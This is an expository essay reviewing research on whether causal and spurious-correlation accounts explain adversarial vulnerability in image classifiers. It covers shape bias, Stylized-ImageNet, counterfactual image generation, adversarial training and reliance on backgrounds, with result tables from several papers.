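The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* recommended the paper but called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative". The meta-review mainly argued that the do-notation adds nothing to the paper's model, because intervening on a variable without causes is the same as conditioning on it.

Conditioning on a digit's position and intervening on it give different results if the label influences the position. Suppose half of a set of digits are 1s and half are 7s, and that writers centre 80% of their 1s but only 40% of their 7s. Conditioning means looking only at the digits that writers centred, and two thirds of those are 1s. Intervening means moving every digit to the centre, so half of the centred digits are 1s. In deep CAMA's graph nothing influences M, so p(x, y | do(m = 0)) and p(x, y | m = 0) are equal, as the paper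 states. The meta-review adds that the model never performs a true intervention or answers a counterfactual question, and that one could remove every causal notion from the paper. Without those notions, the model is a variational autoencoder with its hidden variables split into two groups.

Zhang, Zhang and Li can reply that they did the causal reasoning earlier, when they chose the graph. They accept that the label may influence M in the training data, or that the two may share a cause, but they leave this dependence out because an outside manipulation would remove it. The graph also defines which manipulations are valid and which parts of the network to fine-tune. This reply is fair but limited, because anyone who shifts digits at random already assumes that the shift is independent of the label. A useful test would compare selective fine-tuning with fine-tuning all the weights, or a part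 of the same size chosen without the graph.

After the paper's rebuttal, one reviewer asked for something close to that. The reviewer noted that two existing methods with hidden variables nearly matched deep CAMA on vertical shifts, although deep CAMA did better under PGD, and recommended giving those two methods the same fine-tuning. Other reviewers valued the fine-tuning as a new idea in its own right.

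The meta-review's second objection is to deep CAMA's accuracy, which was below 50% on the full CIFAR-10 task. The model therefore misclassified most images even without an attack. Networks may become more fragile as they become more accurate, as the correlation-based explanation suggests. If so, some of deep CAMA's robustness would just reflect its low accuracy.

The graph does real work in an experiment that has nothing to do with images. Zhang, Zhang and Li generated artificial measurements from a known graph, with causes A of the label, effects X of the label, and other causes C of those effects. An ordinary network receives all of these as one list. The generalised deep CAMA uses

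p(y | a, x, c) ∝ p(y | a) · p(x | y, c)

If the values of C shift, X shifts with them, but both factors on the right stay valid. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply under such shifts, while Deep CAMA's was far less affected. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some effects as other causes, Deep CAMA kept its advantage after a few mistakes but lost it after more. The causal structure therefore matters to the prediction, but the prediction only covers shifts in known causes, and photographs do not come with their causes labelled.

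### Repainting the textures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a much larger change of style on real photographs. They first made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50.

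To reduce networks' reliance on texture, Stylized-ImageNet repaints every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer predicts the class. Tests on networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels confirmed this. Their top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class is among the five highest scores) was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% on the repainted version. A ResNet-50 without this restriction still reached 79.0% on the repainted images, and its shape bias rose to 81%.

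The network trained on repainted images was also more robust to noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion in the study except blur, though it had seen none of them in training. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together lowered the error on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as fog, noise and compression, from 76.7 to 69.3. This supports the idea of intervening on style. But these corruptions are not chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, and the main experiments don't include adversarial attacks.

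Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, made the causal reasoning explicit. Their introduction lists adversarial perturbations among the failures of neural networks and attributes many such failures to shortcuts. They built an image generator with separate components for shape, texture and background, which it combines as

x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

where m is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f is the texture and b is the background. Each component receives its own class label, so the generator can produce a mushroom with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale. A classifier that learns to report only the shape's label has no use for the other two.

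They tested this on digits whose colours or textures go with the class in training and are random at test time:

| Training | Coloured digits | Digits and background coloured | Digits and background textured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
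| Original and counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row is a control in which the extra generated images kept the old link between colour and class. These images hardly helped, so the gain comes from breaking the link. The effects were smaller on ImageNet. The part of the classifier trained to predict shape had a shape bias of 54.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds fell from 7.3 to 3.3 points.

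This is an example of a successful causal prediction. The researchers named the style feature in advance, removed its association with the label and measured the result in a new environment. They did not measure robustness to small perturbations, so they did not test their introduction's claim about adversarial examples.

### Shape bias and small perturbations

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) made the missing measurement in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training, including those of Geirhos and colleagues. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10, because most networks without adversarial training would otherwise score close to zero. Some of their results follow, although the shape bias for training on both kinds of image comes from Sauer and Geiger's measurements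 of the same method.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.15% | 41.12% | 18.39% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.18% | 39.76% | 12.33% |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 0.35 | 74.59% | 46.91% | 22.47% |
| PixMix | 0.26 | 78.09% | 52.99% | 23.02% |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 77.53% | 50.77% | 30.96% |
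| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.05% | 54.23% | 50.70% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 0.24 | 75.58% | 41.66% | 46.86% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.04% | 38.82% | 66.39% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.53% | 28.78% | 52.57% |

The network with the strongest shape bias is the easiest to fool. Its low accuracy on unattacked images explains only part of this, because even among the images it would normally classify correctly, it gets only about a fifth right under attack, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary network. The mildly adversarially trained network has a shape bias of 0.24, so it depends on texture nearly as much as the ordinary network, yet it classifies two and a half times as many images correctly under attack.

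AugMix blends an image with altered copies of itself, PixMix blends it with other pictures, and NoisyMix combines such blending with random noise. AugMix and NoisyMix have nearly the same shape bias and differ by less than four points on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix is 20 points ahead under PGD. Their training recipes differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The result is consistent with a simpler case in the same study, where a network trained on noisy images scored 48.27% under PGD despite an accuracy of only 67.22% on clean images.

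Combined training on repainted and ordinary photographs gained four points under PGD, which gives the causal explanation some support. Related augmentations support it more strongly, since the version meant to favour shape scored 25.18% and the one meant to favour texture scored 16.83%. But the version meant to balance the two scored 25.99%, so a network does not have to stop using texture to get the benefit. These gains are small compared with those from noise or adversarial training, and fragile detail in the textures could account for them.

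A training method can improve robustness to corruptions much more than robustness to attacks, or the reverse. PixMix gains almost 12 points on ImageNet-C but under five against PGD, while adversarial training at 8/255 gains 34 points against PGD but loses 12 on ImageNet-C.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with better recognition of sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, where a preference for shape should help. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5 and then fell. A preference for coarse detail predicted accuracy under attack better than shape bias did, which makes sense because attacks on ImageNet tend to alter fine detail. How fine a feature is relates much more closely to how fragile it is than to whether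 it is causal, as the hoof and the pasture illustrate.

There is evidence on the other side. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 networks at budgets up to 1/255 and compared the results with 106 benchmarks of similarity to human and animal vision. Average similarity was a poor guide to robustness. Averages over comparisons with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation. Yet several tests of shape against texture, including the pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, correlated strongly with robust accuracy. (The conclusion describes these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but the tests of conflicting cues reward shape.)

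The correlation between shape bias and robustness is probably real, but it does not show that relying on shape makes a network robust. Adversarial training raises both, as the last rows of the table show, so a collection that mixes adversarially trained networks with others would show a correlation even if shape bias had no effect on robustness. Training on Stylized-ImageNet increases shape bias directly, but robustness does not increase with it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise that these networks favor texture, and if it is right, shape bias may be a poor measure of what networks rely on.

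### Changes of style and changes nearby

If fragility is what matters, a useful augmentation should produce images close to the originals, where attacks take place. Yoo and Yoon (2025) make roughly this argument in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They show that if an augmentation covers a small region around each image, low loss on the augmented images also keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. They then derive a bound on error under changed conditions that tightens as the region grows.

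The comparison covers five augmentations without adversarial training. Style augmentation uses a neural network to change each picture's style, and on CIFAR it produced no images near the originals. DeepAugment also passes pictures through a neural network, and it produced almost no images near the originals on CIFAR but many on ImageNet. The table gives error rates. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and PACS tests recognition across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

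| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 PGD | ImageNet, ℓ2 PGD | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.54% | 77.67% | 76.16% | 20.2% |
| AugMix | 15.24% | 70.68% | 76.06% | 17.9% |
| RandAugment | 19.65% | 76.30% | 76.09% | 16.6% |
| PixMix | 10.57% | 65.24% | 75.44% | 20.5% |
| DeepAugment | 31.92% | 91.07% | 75.37% | 35.6% |
| Style augmentation | 30.50% | 91.13% | 87.71% | 16.3% |

Style augmentation has the lowest error of all the methods on PACS, where the style of the pictures changes, but the highest error under attack on both datasets. Robustness to new styles therefore does not guarantee robustness to attack. The same augmentation lowered accuracy on OfficeHome, another collection with several kinds of picture, so it does not always help with new styles either.

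The results only moderately support the theory of nearby images. On ImageNet, the gains under attack are below one point. On a smaller version of ImageNet, AugMix produced many nearby images but raised the error from 57.89% to 61.12%. Nearly every network also failed almost completely under the ℓ∞ attack, with error rates above 98% on CIFAR-10. Random changes near an image are a weak substitute for the worst change near it. Yoo and Yoon used only PGD, so stronger attacks could shrink the gains further.

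By the rule set out at the start, these results count against the causal explanation as an account of small perturbations. It predicted that varying style would clearly raise robust accuracy, but the heaviest style changes lowered it. One could object, correctly, that a network trained only on paintings is at a disadvantage on photographs. Appealing to an unmeasured style feature would not help, because the rule excludes assumptions added after the result. The correlation-based explanation did not predict the fall either. It was only compatible with it, because repainted pictures have fragile features of their own. Geirhos and colleagues mention that their paintings contain an excess of fine detail and sharp edges.

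### Augmentation and generated data within adversarial training

Adversarial training already penalises fragile features, so augmentation doesn't need to do this. But robust overfitting remains a problem, and more varied data should reduce it under either explanation.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) tested augmentations on images that record many wavelengths of light instead of the usual three colours. No single augmentation reliably improved robust accuracy, apart from a marginal gain from rotation, but robustness rose steadily as the range of augmentations widened. The causal explanation could account for this, since a wider range covers more of the variation in style. But a wider range also makes the training data more varied in general, and the experiment does not show which of these improved robustness.

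Generated images are more informative, because a generator trained on a dataset normally reproduces its associations, so cows in the generated images still tend to stand on grass. Adding images from diffusion models to adversarial training is known to improve robustness substantially. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports further gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from also using a diffusion model's internal activations to train the classifier. It also reports that this encourages more disentangled features, meaning that different features respond to different aspects of the image. This is not necessarily a causal benefit, because a network can represent grass and cow separately and still use both to predict the label.

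Without adversarial training, diffusion models help less. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) used features from diffusion models trained without labels and found some robustness without extra computation, though less than in the best adversarially trained networks. The choice of timestep, which sets how much noise the diffusion model expects in its input, mattered more than the choice of layer. This again suggests that noise contributes to robustness, as did the comparison with NoisyMix and the ablations of CiiV's random masks.

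In Sauer and Geiger's control with ordinary generated images, digits that kept the link between colour and class raised accuracy on recoloured digits by only about five points. By contrast, generated photographs that presumably keep such links are among the most effective additions to adversarial training. Breaking the link between style and class was essential for classifying recoloured digits, but no one has shown that it is necessary for adversarial robustness.

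## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

Most of the experiments so far change how much a network relies on style and then measure its robustness. Researchers can also start with networks made robust by adversarial training and measure how much they rely on style. Backgrounds suit this test because a researcher can replace the landscape in a photograph without changing the animal.

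As the four-feature example suggested, the two explanations differ here. If spurious correlations in general make models vulnerable, a robust model should rely on them less. Under the correlation-based explanation, the model could rely more on backgrounds that are too large for the attacker to alter, but it could also replace its lost fragile features with coarse content, such as the animal's outline.

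### A regression with core and spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi examine how robustness could increase reliance on spurious features in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In their linear model, the features X follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and fall into two groups, core and spurious. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise W with variance σ_w²:

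Y = Xᵀθ* + W

The true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature. These features correlate with the core ones but add no predictive information once the core features are known, so ordinary training with unlimited data would ignore them.

The adversarial loss is the average squared error after the worst perturbation of ℓp length at most ε. An attacker who knows the learned weights θ can shift the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and shifts it in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. Before the attack, the error follows a normal distribution with variance

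σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

and its average size is √(2/π) · σ_θ, or about 0.8 σ_θ. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives the theorem's closed form:

L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π) · σ_θ · ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two grow with the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size. For an ℓ2 attacker, the size is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. For an ℓ1 attacker, who has a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

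Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome equals the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the budget is 1. The table gives the adversarial loss for two choices of weights. In the last column, the spurious feature is three times as large, and its weight is a third as large to compensate.

| Weights | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker | ℓ∞ attacker, larger spurious feature |
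|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Half on each feature | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.77 |

Splitting the weight raises the ordinary loss from 0.01 to 0.06, but makes the model much more robust to ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Shrinking the weight in a model that uses only the core feature can also lower its adversarial loss, but not below 0.92.

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 constraint limits the total perturbation across all features. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate the perturbation on them, but if it uses more features, the attacker has to spread the perturbation out. An ℓ∞ constraint limits each feature separately, so the attacker can perturb additional features without perturbing the others less. Relying on spurious features then helps only if they are large enough that a perturbation within this limit matters less.

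Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features unless the researchers scaled them up. When the correlation changed at test time, performance also fell more for models that could use every feature than for models restricted to core features.

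The theorem proves only the formula, and the claims about reliance come from these calculations and the argument about the budget. The model puts core and spurious features in separate inputs, which fits backgrounds better than it fits an object's colour. The condition on scale depends on the spurious features adding nothing beyond what the core features provide. In the four-feature example, where the content measurements are noisy, the best classifier under an ℓ∞ attack uses the style feature c even though c is no larger than a.

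### Twenty robust networks on new backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Each was a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained with one of five ℓ2 budgets between 0.25 and 5 or one of five ℓ∞ budgets between 0.5/255 and 8/255. The baselines were an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary ResNet-50.

ImageNet-9 sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One version of its test set pastes each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and a second uses a background from a random picture. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both involve cutting and pasting, so the gap mostly reflects the broken association between background and class. Nine of the ten networks trained with an ℓ2 budget had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ budget did. The ResNet-50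 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. The researchers trained a new final layer on Waterbirds and kept the rest of each network fixed. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. On both benchmarks, the gaps generally grew with the budget used in training.

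The ℓ2 results contradict the general causal prediction. The ℓ∞ results hardly favour either direction, since five or six out of ten is about what we would expect by chance. This matters because most of the defences discussed so far use ℓ∞ budgets.

The difference between the norms fits the theory. An animal and its landscape occupy different pixels, so an ℓ2 attacker who changes the animal has less budget left for the landscape, while an ℓ∞ attacker can change both up to the per-pixel limit.

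Measurements of sensitivity to the object were less consistent. Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings under both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this held only for ℓ2 training. The researchers suggest that with so many similar classes, a smaller change to a background is enough to make it indicate the wrong class, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not measure the scales.

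Further tests gave similar results. A wider ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its ordinary counterpart, and ℓ2 training had similar effects on five other architectures. But some ℓ∞ versions of the wider network had smaller gaps than the ordinary one. The paper acknowledges that its theory can't explain this, because the theory describes how ℓ∞ training can leave spurious features unused but not how such training can reduce existing reliance on them.

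### Is lower accuracy the cause?

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 75.80% of ImageNet images correctly, while the version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classifies only 56.13% correctly. Any network that recognises objects poorly may depend more on backgrounds, whether or not it was adversarially trained.

Moayeri and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on two benchmarks. ImageNet-C distorts both the object and the background, which preserves the association between them. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. As a fraction of ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about the same for adversarially trained and standard networks, but accuracy on ObjectNet was lower for adversarially trained networks. The researchers attribute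 this difference to adversarially trained networks' greater reliance on spurious features.

Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements are consistent with the first point. On ImageNet-C, their ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its accuracy, and the version adversarially trained at 8/255 keeps 53%.

The ObjectNet comparison is weaker because the fraction also depends on accuracy in ordinary networks. In the results of *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 networks, ObjectNet accuracy is 15% of ImageNet accuracy for VGG-13, an older design, 24% for ResNet-50 and 32% for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network. None of these had adversarial training. A fairer comparison pairs networks with similar ImageNet accuracy:

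| Adversarially trained | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Ordinary | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 13.0% | VGG-19 | 72.2% | 13.4% |
| Swin-S | 75.8% | 15.3% | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 17.9% |
| Swin-S | 75.8% | 15.3% | ViT-B | 75.8% | 13.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 17.7% | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 20.0% |

Compared with ordinary networks of similar ImageNet accuracy, the adversarially trained networks do slightly worse on ObjectNet in three pairs and better in one. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's ObjectNet accuracy by 9.4 points, from 27.1% to 17.7%, but the adversarially trained version is only 2.3 points behind the ordinary network it is paired with. Lower ImageNet accuracy could therefore account for much of the fall on ObjectNet, but the pairs can't establish this because their networks also differ in architecture.

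*ImageNet-E* (2023), which uses a diffusion model to edit one property of a photograph at a time, raises a related doubt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 loses after each edit.

| Edit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler background texture | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| More complex background texture | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Random background | 13.34 | 15.25 |
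| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.26 | 25.51 |
| Object shrunk and moved | 26.46 | 32.51 |
| Object turned in a random direction | 25.12 | 31.96 |

Random backgrounds hurt the adversarially trained network only about two points more than the standardly trained one. Shrinking, moving or turning the object hurts it four to seven points more, even though none of these edits gives the object a background from another picture. Adversarial training seems to make the network cope worse with many kinds of unusual pictures, so a larger loss on new backgrounds doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on backgrounds.

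This objection applies less to ImageNet-9 because its two test sets differ only in where the new backgrounds come from. It would still help to compare the robust networks with ordinary networks of the same accuracy, which could be obtained by stopping their training early, for example.

### Newer tests of robust networks

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, used a diffusion model to repaint everything around the object. Some of the new backgrounds follow a description of the original scene, while others are vividly coloured or textured. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures:

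| Training | Original | Described scene | Coloured | Textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 0.5/255 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 43.4% |

The network in the second row is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on the original pictures, but it loses 24 points on coloured backgrounds, while the ordinary network loses 10. Its slightly lower accuracy on the originals can hardly explain that difference. In this test, adversarial training with the ℓ∞ norm evidently doesn't make a network less sensitive to backgrounds.

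These results call for caution, partly because Malik and colleagues selected pictures that an ensemble of ordinary networks, including ResNet-50, classified well, which favours ordinary training. Also, a bright red background is not typical of any other class, so it may interfere with recognising the object even if the network has not learned to associate backgrounds with labels. When the new background resembled the original scene, the network trained at 8/255 lost 4.5 points and the ordinary network lost 4.6.

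*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether larger robust networks recognise the same content as people. The researchers used four networks, including Swin-L, which has about 197 million parameters. With an image generator, they created 1,008 pictures that two robust networks classify differently, each with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

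Each network agreed with the participants about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average has to be 50%, however well the networks match human judgement, because whenever two networks give opposite answers to a question with two options, a person must agree with exactly one of them. The similar rates show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to human judgement than the others.

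A more telling test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only within small neighbourhoods of natural images. The study didn't vary backgrounds, so it can't show whether the disagreements come from style, but its results count against the idea that a robust network must have found the content people use.

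### When ℓ∞ training reduces the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the smaller gaps after some ℓ∞ training. It studies two classes and two features. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it with probability ζ. Each feature has a separability m, and a feature with a larger m is easier to classify by. For a feature that is a single measurement, m is the square of its average distance from zero, divided by its noise variance.

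Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the network does. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

1. They fit a linear classifier to clean data and use it to perturb every training example once.
2. They fit a second classifier to the perturbed data and compare the two classifiers on test data where the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

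The second classifier generally did worse on the balanced test data under ℓ2 perturbations, but it could do better under ℓ∞ perturbations. With a moderate correlation, it did better under ℓ∞ perturbations across a wide range of separabilities. With a very strong correlation, it did so only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong, both kinds of perturbation made the second classifier worse.

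A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose both features have an average distance of 1 from zero, and an ℓ∞ attacker moves each by 0.01 against the label. If the spurious feature matches the label 60% of the time, its average product with the label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the attack removes 5% of that. The core feature loses only 1%, so the second classifier should shift weight towards it. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its average product is 0.9, and the two features lose nearly equal shares. If it is then also twice as far from zero, it loses about 0.6%, which gives it the advantage. An ℓ2 attacker moves the feature with the larger weight more, and this is usually the core feature, which removes the benefit of shifting weight towards it.

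These conditions might explain why the ℓ∞ networks gave mixed results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, but nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues used only two-dimensional synthetic data, because separability is hard to measure or control in photographs. Training with a new perturbation at every step gave similar results, which supports the two-stage simplification, at least for linear classifiers.

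Their comparisons also use the same noise variance for every feature, so a more separable feature is always a larger one. In the four-feature example, a and b both have a separability of 4, yet an attacker can reverse b but barely affect a. So separability can't replace scale in predicting an attack's effect. To apply the theory to images, researchers would need to measure separability and scale for both the object and the background, then predict which networks will show a smaller gap.

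### A colour cue that helps under attack

If spurious correlations cause vulnerability, adding one to the training data should make a network easier to fool. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising one colour channel of every image by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the rest the opposite tint. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these images with standard training and attacked it on test images with the same association between colour and class.

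Networks trained with a stronger association were more accurate on clean images, as expected from a helpful cue. They were also more accurate under attack, where the gain was up to four times as large. The result was similar when the researchers used brightness instead of colour.

The correlation-based explanation accounts for this by treating the colour as a useful robust feature. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, so an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can undo only an eighth of it, and the colour still helps the network rule out half the classes during an attack. In causal terms the colour is style, since turning a dog green doesn't make it another animal. A causal account that blames spurious correlations in general predicts an effect in the wrong direction here.

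The experiment is artificial, as the paper says, and the benefit depends on the cue still holding at test time. If the colours were reversed, relying on them would cause errors even without an attack. In a more natural version using ImageNet-9, the researchers fine-tuned networks either on pictures with backgrounds from the same class as the object or on pictures with random backgrounds, and tested each network on pictures of the same kind. Informative backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

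### Which spurious features does the causal account mean?

A defender of the causal account can reply that it does not concern features such as pastures or strong colours. Moayeri and colleagues describe the features blamed in earlier papers as imperceptible, and accept that the ones they studied may be different. This reply works better for CausalAdv, which concerns small perturbations, than for *Causal Information Bottleneck*, which names background and colour as likely sources of vulnerability.

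Moayeri and colleagues also list Ilyas and colleagues among those who say vulnerability comes from spurious features. But Ilyas and colleagues' definitions don't depend on whether a feature is spurious, so the background results don't contradict them.

There is some evidence that adversarial training reduces reliance on some kinds of style but not others. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 84.3% to 78.1%, but raised its accuracy on sketches from 40.1% to 45.1% and on other renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, from 53.5% to 59.4%. The study interprets such results as a sign that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape. These networks seem to rely less on fine texture but no less on backgrounds, as in the four-feature example, where the classifier that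 does best under attack drops d and keeps c.

Restricting the causal account to imperceptible changes makes it compatible with all of this, but the features it then uses to explain adversarial examples are useful non-robust features by definition. Both explanations therefore predict that adversarial training will remove these features, and neither implies anything about backgrounds. The causal account's only remaining distinct claim is that these features come from style rather than content, so they should stop predicting the label once style is no longer correlated with it.

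*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) comes close to testing it. The researchers perturbed Waterbirds images towards the wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained networks on them, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations focused most on the backgrounds. Networks trained on plausible counterfactuals, which are edits that change the predicted class while keeping the picture realistic, focused more on the bird. These networks also beat ordinary training by 12% on the group of test images where they did worst.

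This suggests that adversarial perturbations can carry information about style when the training data link style closely to the label, which supports the restricted claim for at least one dataset. Waterbirds was designed to have an unusually strong link, so the result doesn't show that fragile features are always style. Attention to the background also doesn't show whether the network responds to a faint pattern that the attack added there or to the visible landscape, which is a robust feature.
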